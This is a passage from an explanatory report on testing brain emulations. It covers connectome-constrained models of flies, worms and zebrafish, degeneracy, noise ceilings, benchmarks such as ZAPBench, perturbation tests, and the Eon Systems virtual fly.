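A neuron's ion channels determine how it responds to input. Depending on its mixture of channels, a cell may fire steadily, fire in bursts or stay silent. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties, in effect assuming that these differences average out.

Gap junctions are also missing from FlyWire, and Dorkenwald and colleagues expect finding them to require higher-resolution images. A model without them lacks the direct electrical links that make some neurons act together. Neuropeptides are even harder to map, because they drift through the fluid between cells and can reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of which worm neurons can signal to which others by peptide, and reports that these links form a dense network of their own.

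Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated that 13 percent of the cell bodies in their images were glia or other non-neuronal cells, and they proofread only a few astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia. Kyllmann and Keesey note that astrocytes regulate both how synapses transmit signals and how they change. A model without astrocytes might reproduce a minute of activity correctly but still learn incorrectly.

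Some omissions are harmless because the missing details can be filled in from elsewhere. If all neurons of one type have similar ion channels, for example, a modeller can measure the channels in other animals. An omission is harmful when two brains with the same wiring behave differently because they differ in something the map leaves out.

### Two networks with one connectome

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, investigated how often that could happen using pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, represents the brain, and the researchers know everything about it because it is a program. The other, the student, represents the emulation. It has the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons.

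Networks of this kind usually follow an equation such as

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, \phi(g_j x_j + b_j) + I_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $I_i$ is the outside input to neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is the function that converts a neuron's activity into its output. The gain $g_j$ sets how steeply neuron $j$ responds, and the bias $b_j$ shifts the level at which it becomes active. The teacher and student have the same $J_{ij}$, and training sets the student's gains and biases.

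A student trained only to perform the same task as the teacher can succeed while its neurons behave quite differently from the teacher's. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same work, Beiran says that the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics. A much smaller network shows why. Suppose neurons A and B receive the same input $u$ and connect equally strongly to an output neuron. If we ignore the biases and the curve, a teacher with gains of 1 for A and 3 for B produces $u + 3u = 4u$. A student with gains of 3 and 1 also produces $4u$. The two networks have the same wiring and output, but if an experimenter silences A, the teacher's output drops to $3u$ and the student's to $u$.

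Recording A alone is enough to identify the wrong student, because once A's gain is known to be 1, the total output of $4u$ means B's gain must be 3. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found something similar in large networks. When they trained students to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the students predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Their teachers included one based on the wiring that drives a fly larva's muscles and one based on the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

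The number of neurons they had to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always some mixture of five patterns, its dimensionality is five. When the student had no connectome, recording a subset of neurons did not lead to correct predictions for the rest. This is partly because a student with the wiring of 1,000 neurons has to find 2,000 gains and biases, while a student without the wiring also has to find up to a million connection strengths.

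This is the best theoretical case for the value of a connectome, but it assumes that the student's equation has the same form as the teacher's and that the student's wiring contains no errors. A real modeller has neither advantage. A fly watching stripes under a microscope may also use only a few of the patterns its brain can produce. Recordings made then would determine the properties that matter for watching stripes, but might not determine others.

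In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024), Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues similarly divide the work between wiring and experiment. The connectome shows which fly neurons can affect each other. They propose estimating how strongly by activating neurons in living flies with light and using the wiring as the starting assumption in the statistics. The order of work matters for an upload because destructive scanning ends any chance of recording from the animal. A team that scans first has to use measurements from other animals to fill in what is missing.

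### Degeneracy in a crab's stomach

Biologists call the problem with A and B degeneracy, meaning that different neural parameters can produce the same activity or behaviour. Their standard example is the pyloric circuit, a few neurons that fire in a fixed order to move a crab's stomach. Modellers often reduce it to three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of such a model, varying the synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that very different versions could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

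Later models gave the same result. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the model circuits all produced the same firing order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94 percent of their allowed range. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic* reviews measurements from real animals, in which conductances (how easily current passes through a cell's channels and synapses) differ several-fold between circuits with nearly identical activity. Extreme temperatures reveal these differences, because the rhythm then breaks down differently in each animal.

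In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a model of the same rhythm, the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. This is the most awkward result for a wiring check, because a wiring diagram contains hardly any information about channels, whereas synapse counts give a modeller at least a hint about synaptic strength. In this circuit, the scan therefore leaves out the numbers that matter more.

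Degeneracy partly helps someone building a species-generic emulation, because many settings produce a normal rhythm and the modeller only has to find one of them. An upload, however, has to match the setting of one particular animal, or at least have a setting that makes it respond to heat, drugs and learning as that animal would. The animal's wiring and normal rhythm don't show which setting that is.

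### What the worm shows

Researchers can best compare wiring with function in *C. elegans*, because its wiring map is old, small and available for several individuals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons can be switched on by a beam of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron in the head and watched which others responded. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

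Under strict statistical criteria, one neuron reliably drove the other in 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent. Directly wired pairs were more likely than others to meet these criteria. But many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs that were not directly wired showed a strong one.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues did not simply compare responses with synapse counts. They built a model from the connectome, with signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing, and stimulated its neurons one by one. The pairs for which the model predicted large responses did tend to respond more strongly. Overall, though, the fit was poor. They measured it with

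$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared errors of the prediction}}{\text{squared deviations from the average}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction. They got a value below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they instead fitted the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor.

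Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron with no direct connection to it. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. A systematic search turned up 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely without synapses, some of them in less than a second.

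The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of wiring. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain moves far more slowly than normal worms. Responses varied between trials and animals in size, timing and sign. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions about timing and other properties could explain some of the model's failure. The model's poor score therefore doesn't measure how little information the wiring contains.

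In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, one of whom also worked on the atlas, predicted neural responses much better from the same wiring. They used a noisy linear model that allowed connections only where the connectome has a synapse, and they learned the connection strengths from recordings in which experimenters had stimulated neurons. They then tested the model on worms they had not used to fit it (a held-out test). Its predictions matched individual neurons' responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. It also predicted the responses of neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated cell, using connections through intermediate neurons. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome didn't improve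 the predictions.

The two results can be reconciled. Taking connection strengths from anatomy fails, but learning them from activity succeeds, with anatomy limiting where the connections can be. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory would lead us to expect this. The results are also good evidence that the worm's wiring diagram is broadly right, although shuffling the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of partners would be a stricter control than matching sparsity alone.

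The 92 percent is a share of the reproducibility of the responses, so if worms differ a lot, a model can come close to that limit and still predict any single response badly. The success also doesn't show that the model works for the right reason. A model restricted to synapses has to explain RID's influence by a chain of synapses, so it would predict that the influence continues when the worm can't release peptides, but in the mutants it shrank or vanished. The model can therefore be a good simulation of normal worms and still not emulate the peptide signalling. Because it pools data from many worms, it also describes a typical worm rather than a particular one.

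### Adding molecules to the map

One way to fill in the missing chemistry is to look it up by cell type. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) reports that researchers now have gene-expression profiles for every cell in the worm. Researchers built the draft map of the worm's peptide signalling by combining profiles like these with anatomy and laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The same approach could work in flies, since Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male's neurons to a cell type in an earlier map. Cell types are also becoming more stable. An earlier comparison between two fly maps led researchers to revise more than 44 percent of the cell types, while the male map led them to revise the types of only about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons.

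This lookup supplies the typical value for the cell type, so two flies that have learned different things would get the same receptors at the same synapses. Gene expression indicates which proteins a cell is making, but not how many are at a particular synapse. The lookup can therefore greatly improve a generic emulation but do little for an upload of a particular individual.

An upload would need molecular measurements from the scanned brain itself. Researchers can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins and locate them with a light microscope, which an electron microscope's grey images don't allow. Kyllmann and Keesey list high-resolution light imaging and barcoding among the advances that may make whole-brain mapping affordable. Barcoding gives each neuron its own combination of molecular tags so that software can tell it from its neighbours. This mainly helps with tracing, and labelling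 receptors and channels would be additional work. At a workshop in February 2025, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that inferring what a brain does from the usual data is so hard that the field may need molecular measurements, according to the Carboncopies (2025) newsletter.

A team can test whether molecular labels are worth having by building the model with and without them and comparing how well each version predicts recordings not used to build either. If the labels are useful, the labelled version should also need recordings from fewer neurons to reach the same accuracy.

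### Testing the method on synthetic tissue

Every error estimate for a real brain compares one imperfect reconstruction with another, because nobody has the correct wiring diagram to check against. The Brain Emulation Challenge, which the Carboncopies Foundation is developing, avoids this problem by using neural circuits generated on a computer, so the organisers know the wiring and cell properties exactly. They will produce the datasets that researchers would collect from such a circuit, competing teams will use the data to reconstruct it, and the organisers will score each result against the original. In December 2025 the foundation wrote that it was approaching the launch.

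With synthetic tissue, a tester can measure how often the invented memory of 20 connections survives. The tester can put thousands of such groups into the circuit, run the imaging, tracing and proofreading, and count how many groups come out intact. The tester doesn't have to assume that errors are independent, because the count reflects the broken twigs and fused neighbouring cells that actually occur in the reconstruction. The tester can also degrade one thing at a time, for example by blurring the images or withholding the ion channels, and measure how much worse the finished model gets.

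Synthetic brains also give testers true emulations, which they otherwise lack. A tester can copy an artificial circuit exactly and run that copy alongside slightly flawed ones, such as a copy with the right wiring but the wrong gains. If a proposed test passes both, it can't distinguish a true emulation of a real brain from one with the same flaw either.

The results carry over to real brains only as far as the synthetic tissue resembles real tissue. If the synthetic tissue lacks neuropeptides, methods that ignore them will score better than they should, and software tuned to clean artificial images may fail on a torn section. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a fly. A low score is more informative, because a team that can't recover a circuit built from known parts is unlikely to recover one that also contains unknown parts.

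## Checking neural activity against the living brain

Nobody knows a real brain's correct parameters, so testers compare a model's activity with recordings from the living animal. Neural fidelity is how closely the two agree. Recordings can expose errors that a scan can't, such as a synapse with the wrong strength. But they cover only some of the neurons for a short time, and a model can match them even if it works differently from the brain.

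### Setting up the comparison

In a held-out test, the tester sets some recordings aside before anyone builds or tunes the model, then checks the model's predictions against them. Without such a test, a good score may mostly reflect how many parameters the modeller could adjust. The difficulty depends on which recordings the tester holds back. The last few minutes of a session are easier to predict, since the animal is often still seeing the same stimuli as before. It is harder to predict the response to a new kind of stimulus, or the activity of neurons whose recordings the modeller never saw.

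The tester also has to choose what to compare, commonly each neuron's average firing rate, the correlations between neurons, the timing of spikes, or patterns of activity across the whole population. A model can match one of these without matching another. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025) built artificial circuits with two areas that are active together in about half the trials and quiet together in the rest. A model whose areas were always half active would match the circuit's averages but not its activity in any single trial. They therefore also scored how well a model reproduced the spread of activity from trial to trial.

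### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given that a neuron responds differently each time the animal meets the same stimulus. To calculate it, write a neuron's response on one trial as $s + n$, where $s$ is its average response to that stimulus and $n$ is random noise. If $s$ varies across stimuli with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, then two repeats of the same set of stimuli have a correlation of

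$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

A perfect model of the average response predicts $s$ every time. Its correlation with a single trial is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If two repeat recordings from the same brain correlate at 0.6, the ceiling on a model's correlation with either one is $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. A model that scores 0.70 has therefore reached about 90 percent of that ceiling, although 0.70 looks mediocre on its own.

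The choice of units can flatter a model. Many researchers prefer to report the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. By that measure the same model explains 49 percent of the variance out of a possible 60, or 82 percent of what is attainable. The ceiling also rises if the tester averages several repeats before making the comparison, because averaging removes noise. With $K$ repeats it becomes

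$$\sqrt{\frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

which is about 0.97 for ten repeats. A correlation of 0.70 with a ten-trial average is only 72 percent of the ceiling. Anyone who reports a percentage of the ceiling should therefore say how many repeats went into it.

An emulation raises a further problem because it should have noise of its own. If someone built a perfect emulation of the brain in this example and ran it once per stimulus, each run would be like one more repeat from the original brain and would correlate with a recorded trial at 0.6. A smooth prediction of the average response would score higher than the perfect emulation, at 0.77. The tester should therefore average many runs of the emulation before comparing it with the brain, and separately check that its runs vary as much as the brain's trials do.

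The formula also treats as noise everything that the stimulus doesn't determine, including the effects of the animal's hunger, its alertness or a smell in the room. A model that receives information about these, for instance from the activity of other neurons, can score above the ceiling. So the ceiling limits only predictions made from the stimulus alone, and some of the brain's apparent unpredictability comes from factors the experimenters didn't record.

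### Yes-or-no predictions from the fly's wiring

Shiu and colleagues tested their whole-brain fly model mostly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar, or whether switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis. They thought the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, given its many assumptions. Overall, 91 percent of the 164 predictions tested agreed with experiments, though some press accounts put the model's accuracy at 95 percent.

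The 95 percent probably comes from one large group of these tests. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted the base of its proboscis. They compared the results with the model's predictions for the motor neuron that makes this movement.

| | Fly moved its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
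| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Most types don't move the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 of them, or 87 percent. The positive predictions are better evidence, because only 14 types caused any movement and the model was right in 10 of the 11 cases where it predicted movement. It missed the other four. Excluding this screen, the model's accuracy on its other predictions was 84 percent.

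Some of the remaining predictions were hard to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, though not strongly enough to override a lot of sugar. In living flies, activating them reduced proboscis extension to weak but not strong sugar water. In the antennal grooming circuit, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would drive the cell strongly, and imaging confirmed it. A modeller who counted only direct synapses would probably have expected both groups to do so.

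Two of the model's mistakes probably come from its simplifications. It wrongly predicted that activating a cell type called Phantom would not move the proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and because every neuron in the model is silent at rest, inhibiting one has no effect. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues disabled an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, it had the same effect as silencing the cell.

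As a control, they shuffled the model's connection strengths at random. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes per second, the motor neuron became active in only one of 100 shuffled models, but in every run of the unshuffled one. This is good evidence that the wiring matters, though a randomly rewired brain is a weak comparison. The tests also cover only short routes through a brain that is otherwise silent. Even the strongest sugar input made only 455 of about 127,400 model neurons fire. A living fly's brain is active all the time, so the 91 percent figure is very little evidence of how well the model would match a recording of the whole brain.

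### Fitting a fly's visual system to a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring did not determine 734 of the model's parameters, such as how fast each type of neuron responds. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They then compared the model with results from 26 earlier studies.

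The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and focused on the ten that did the task best. Some neurons respond more to brightening and others to dimming, and experiments had established the preference of 32 types. The median prediction of the trained networks was right for all 32. It also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, as sensitive to the direction of motion. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknown parameters also predicted the brightening or dimming preferences accurately, so training contributed little to that result. These untrained networks predicted direction sensitivity poorly, so the wiring alone was not enough for that.

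The 50 versions had the same wiring and training, but some neurons responded differently from one version to another. T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion in living flies. In one cluster of versions it did the same, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the last it had no preference. The clusters' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The versions in which T4c preferred the wrong direction therefore had only 0.4 percent more error on average than those that matched the fly. This is another example of degeneracy, even though much of the model's wiring was fixed in advance.

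A single kind of recording removes most of this ambiguity. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions of their model in which T4c preferred upward motion, those versions also had the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that send signals to T4. This is a smaller-scale example of the teacher-student result, in which recordings from a few neurons were enough to predict the others once the wiring was known.

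The modellers chose a circuit that others had already studied thoroughly, so the test was not blind. The network also suggests that some less-studied neuron types, such as TmY3, may detect motion. Experimenters could check these predictions as a blind test.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

Neither fly model was tested against a recording of a whole brain. The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), provides one from a zebrafish larva whose brain researchers are also mapping. It covers 71,721 neurons, filmed for about two hours under nine conditions, including drifting stripes, darkness and flashes of light. Models receive a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The benchmark uses the first 70 percent of most conditions for training, the next 10 percent for choosing between models,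 and the last 20 percent for testing. It holds out one condition entirely, in which the left and right sides of the fish's view turn light or dark.

A model's score is its mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual brightness. The benchmark measures brightness relative to each neuron's baseline, so an error of 0.018 means predictions are off by about 1.8 percent of the baseline on average. Lueckmann and colleagues also scored two crude methods that involve no training. One assumes that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other looks up its average response to the current stimulus. Most trained models did better than the crude methods, but fewer than half of the training runs beat the stimulus lookup when predicting about 30 seconds ahead from only a few seconds of activity.

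Scores have improved only slightly since then. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, lists results for predicting one step (about a second) ahead from a few seconds of activity. The best model designed by people, which works directly on the video, has an error of 0.0182. Aster, an AI agent that writes and improves programs, matched this score with less than 1/190 of the computing. A system from Google reached 0.0176, about 3 percent lower. The best model from the initial search in Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, combines recent activity with a learned summary of the whole brain's state and a set of learned numbers for each neuron. It was built before the fish's wiring was available.

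Nobody knows whether 0.0176 is close to the best possible score for this recording. Lueckmann and colleagues explain that the brain is partly random and that the fish may have been responding to unrecorded smells, sounds or changes in its own chemistry. Most conditions repeat a stimulus several times, so a tester could estimate a ceiling for those conditions, but only for predictions based on the stimulus alone.

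Lueckmann and colleagues also call their error measure very limited. It can favor a model that predicts no activity at all. If a neuron has a brightness of 1 in a fifth of all time steps and 0 in the rest, a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.2. A model that is active as often as the neuron, but at unrelated times, is wrong in 32 percent of steps, so its error is higher, at 0.32. To catch this, they suggest also checking whether predicted activity has realistic statistics, for example whether it fluctuates at the right speeds.

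### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Time-Mix was one of the models that did well on ZAPBench when given several minutes of activity. It predicts each neuron from that neuron's own past, using the same formula for all of them, so no neuron in the model can influence any other. Time-Mix still did about as well as much more elaborate models, so a good score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model has captured how the fish's neurons interact.

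The most impressive predictions of mouse brain activity also come from models that don't copy its wiring. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex in *Nature*. They trained an artificial neural network on the activity of neurons in mice watching videos. It could then predict responses in new mice after a little extra training, and responses to kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on. These tests are harder than the ones most brain models face. But each mouse neuron corresponds to an output at the end of the network, so deleting one would leave the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse affects the cells it connects to.

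*Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in humans. A speech and language model accurately predicted brain activity during everyday conversations, although its design doesn't reflect biology. The paper contrasts this model with a detailed biological model of the entire cortex that reproduces recorded activity but can't perform any meaningful behaviour. By the definitions used here, the speech model is a simulation of the activity it predicts, however accurate it becomes.

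Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish to test how well a model can predict neural activity without capturing the mechanism that produces it. The fish's visual circuit has 36 units, and the researchers knew every connection. They had a language model write and repeatedly improve programs that predicted the units' activity while the fish watched moving stripes. The best program's average error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods on the three patterns of motion used in training, but it did much worse on a fourth pattern.

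They could also compare the program's internal workings with the circuit. In the simulated fish, a group of late-stage units gets its information from an earlier stage, but in the winning program these units depended mainly on one another. The program had learned to extrapolate from their recent activity instead of computing what the fish was seeing.

The researchers then ran the search again with the circuit's wiring diagram, which listed the connections but not their strengths. The new best program did much better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and roughly how strong they are. Its error in reproducing the units' influence on one another was more than 30 times smaller than the earlier program's. This supports using a connectome as a constraint, but the conditions were favourable because the data included every unit and the search also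 used hints about the circuit's layers and what each input does.

In another experiment, the simulated fish's true circuit received the past activity but no visual input. It predicted activity less accurately than assuming no change would, because without input the circuit settles to rest. A benchmark that leaves out part of what the animal senses can therefore rank the correct mechanism below a naive guess.

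### Switching neurons on and off

Ordinary recordings make it hard to tell mechanisms apart because neurons that work together are usually active together. If two areas are always active in the same trials, the first may drive the second, or each may drive the other. In a perturbation test, the experimenter breaks this correlation by switching on, silencing or removing chosen neurons, then compares how the model and the brain respond. If silencing the second area changes activity in the first, signals must be flowing back to it.

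Sourmpis and colleagues turned this example into an experiment. They tuned two artificial circuits to have almost identical ordinary activity, though only one had connections back from the second area to the first. They then fitted two kinds of network to recordings from each circuit. In the generic network, a type neuroscientists often use, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. In the constrained network, as in cortex, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited them all (Dale's law), and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. The constrained network's neurons also fired spikes, and its fitting favoured sparse connections between areas.

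The researchers did the same with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout for water after a touch on a whisker. The models contained 1,500 neurons from six areas of cortex. Experimenters had previously silenced each area in turn during the task, so the researchers could silence the same areas in their models and compare the change in how often the animal licked. Neither kind of network had been fitted to any perturbed trials.

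| Error (lower is better) | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial circuit without feedback, ordinary trials | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| The same circuit, perturbed trials | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Mouse cortex, ordinary trials | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mouse cortex, change in licking when an area is silenced | 21 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

The generic network fits better in both cases on ordinary trials, which were also held out. A tester who relied on those trials would have picked the model that did worse when neurons were switched on or off. As evidence of which model has the better mechanism, the ordinary test has a likelihood ratio near or even below 1, and the perturbation test has a higher one.

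The mouse result is modest, though. The constrained model's predictions were still off by 16 percentage points on average, and it underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. Sourmpis and colleagues couldn't compare neural activity during the silencing, because the experimenters had recorded only behaviour in those sessions. The difference was larger for the artificial circuits, but the generic network's error of 1.15 varied a lot between fits.

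Perturbations could settle a disagreement about how well signals travel across the fly's brain. Some analyses of the wiring find a short path between almost any two neurons, which suggests that a signal could spread everywhere. Pospisil and colleagues applied a simple model of activity to the same kind of data and found many small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. They say that perturbation experiments are needed to resolve the question.

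Nobody can try every perturbation. A fly brain has almost ten billion pairs of neurons, and even the worm atlas missed about a third of the pairs in the head. Testers have to sample, and they should choose the perturbations at random and keep them secret until the modellers have finalized their model. Otherwise the modellers can train the model on the same responses used to test it. Perturbing several neurons at once in some tests would also help, because a model can get each neuron's separate effect right and still combine the effects wrongly.

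### What the recordings miss

Even a perfect match to the best available recording would leave much untested, because no recording captures everything a brain does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. Worm recordings capture roughly half of the animal's 302 neurons. In larval zebrafish, estimates of coverage go up to about 80 percent, and ZAPBench covers 71,721 of the brain's roughly 100,000 neurons, a little over 70 percent. In mice, imaging can reach about a million cortical neurons, or 1.4 percent of the brain's neurons.

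Neurons missing from a recording matter less if the wiring is known and the model can infer their activity. A tester can check those inferences by withholding the activity of some recorded neurons from the modeller and scoring the model's predictions for them. The withheld neurons should resemble those the microscope misses, which in ZAPBench lie mostly on the underside of the brain, where the images are unclear. Withholding a random sample of the visible neurons would probably make the model look better than it is.

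Most large recordings are also slow. They rely on calcium indicators, proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell, so they show an after-effect of spikes instead of the spikes themselves. The ZAPBench microscope took 914 milliseconds to scan the brain once, and a zebrafish neuron can fire about a hundred times in that interval. The team also used an indicator in the cell nucleus, where calcium changes even more slowly. This recording could not distinguish between two models that disagree about which of two neurons fires five milliseconds before the other, yet the order of spikes can determine whether a synapse grows stronger or weaker. Voltage imaging shows individual spikes, but so far only in tens of thousands of neurons.

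Recording sessions are short because the light needed for imaging gradually damages the tissue. ZAPBench covers two hours of activity in one paralysed fish that was given only visual stimuli. When the fish tried to swim, the signals it sent to its tail moved the picture beneath it. A model that matches the whole session might still fail when the fish is hungry, asleep, smelling food or learning something over several days.

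The recordings also include almost no chemical data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides on a large scale is even harder than recording neurons. If dopamine made a circuit more excitable halfway through a session, the recording would show only a change in activity. A modeller could reproduce that change by adjusting synapses, but the model would then respond wrongly to a drug that blocks dopamine. A tester could catch the error by giving the drug to the living animal, simulating the dopamine block in the model and comparing the responses.

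### Finding out which details matter

Testers can also use these comparisons to find out which biological details an emulation needs. They build a coarse model and a detailed one from the same data, then check whether the added detail improves predictions of held-out activity and perturbations. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with cell types. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and the four subtypes of T5 into another, did not make the predictions worse. When they also gave all excitatory types one shared set of properties and all inhibitory types another, the model predicted about as poorly as a network with random properties. For this circuit, the useful level of detail lies somewhere between two or three cell types and 64.

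They also withheld parts of the wiring data. With a list of connections but no synapse counts, the network could predict which neurons respond to direction, but it needed the counts to predict which direction each neuron prefers. Knowing which connections excite and which inhibit was enough to predict whether a neuron prefers brightening or dimming. So even within one small circuit, the detail needed depends on which property of the neurons the tester wants to predict.

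Sourmpis and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their constrained network. Removing either Dale's law or local inhibition made its predictions of the effects of perturbations much worse. Replacing the spiking neurons with smoother ones made no significant difference in the artificial circuits. The researchers suspect this is because their perturbations were broad and long-lasting, and that spikes may matter when timing has to be precise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that emulations can leave out spikes.

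A detailed model can also score worse than a coarse one for reasons unrelated to the value of its detail. It usually has more unknown parameters, is harder to fit, and may rely on inaccurate measurements. The constrained network fitted ordinary mouse activity worse than the generic one, partly because it was harder to optimise, yet its constraints made it better at predicting perturbations. Both versions therefore need to be fitted with equal effort, and if both score far below the noise ceiling, a tie between them is only weak evidence that the detail doesn't matter.

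If the coarse model is at the ceiling, added detail can't raise its score on that test. The tester then needs a harder test, such as one with a drug, a new stimulus or a longer session. If the coarse model stays at the ceiling on all of these, that is good evidence of scale separation for the activity tested. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this work first in worms, larval fish and flies, with activity, wiring and molecular measurements from the same individuals. In those animals, it is practical to collect details that the model may turn out not to need.

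## Checking behaviour

A model can match the available recordings and still fail to act like the animal, because small errors may add up once the brain controls a body. Most people will also judge an emulation by its behaviour, since anyone can watch a video. But lifelike movement can come from many things besides a lifelike brain. The best-known example is the virtual fly that Eon Systems released in March 2026.

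### Inside the Eon fly

In the video, the fly follows an invisible taste trail towards food drawn as slices of banana. Dust builds up, so the fly stops, grooms itself, walks on and eats. Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch-sensitive cells in the antennae. The integrate-and-fire brain model by Shiu and colleagues then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program turns the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands, which the body's controllers carry out for another 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. Eon acknowledges that a 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours.

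Most of the hand-picked cells are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and a few others trigger grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which recruit one another, so the chosen cells carry only a very small share of the signals a real brain sends to the body. Eon compares them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating its engine.

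The Eon fly's emulated brain does not produce its leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to go forward into coordinated movements of six legs. The Eon fly has none of these neurons and instead walks with slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, its virtual body, that were trained to imitate real flies. People also decided how strongly each stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how sharply each descending neuron turns the body. Eon describes these settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

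The fly's eyes feed a separate model of the visual system, whose output Eon describes as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, this model produces the glowing neural activity shown beside the fly in the video. The activity viewers see therefore has little to do with the fly's behaviour.

Eon is open about most of this in its write-up, including the lack of learning and internal states. The company adds that the body has no escape response yet, and it warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. The announcement two days earlier, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), was bolder. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without defining it, though he did mention that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the team couldn't trace the motor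 neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

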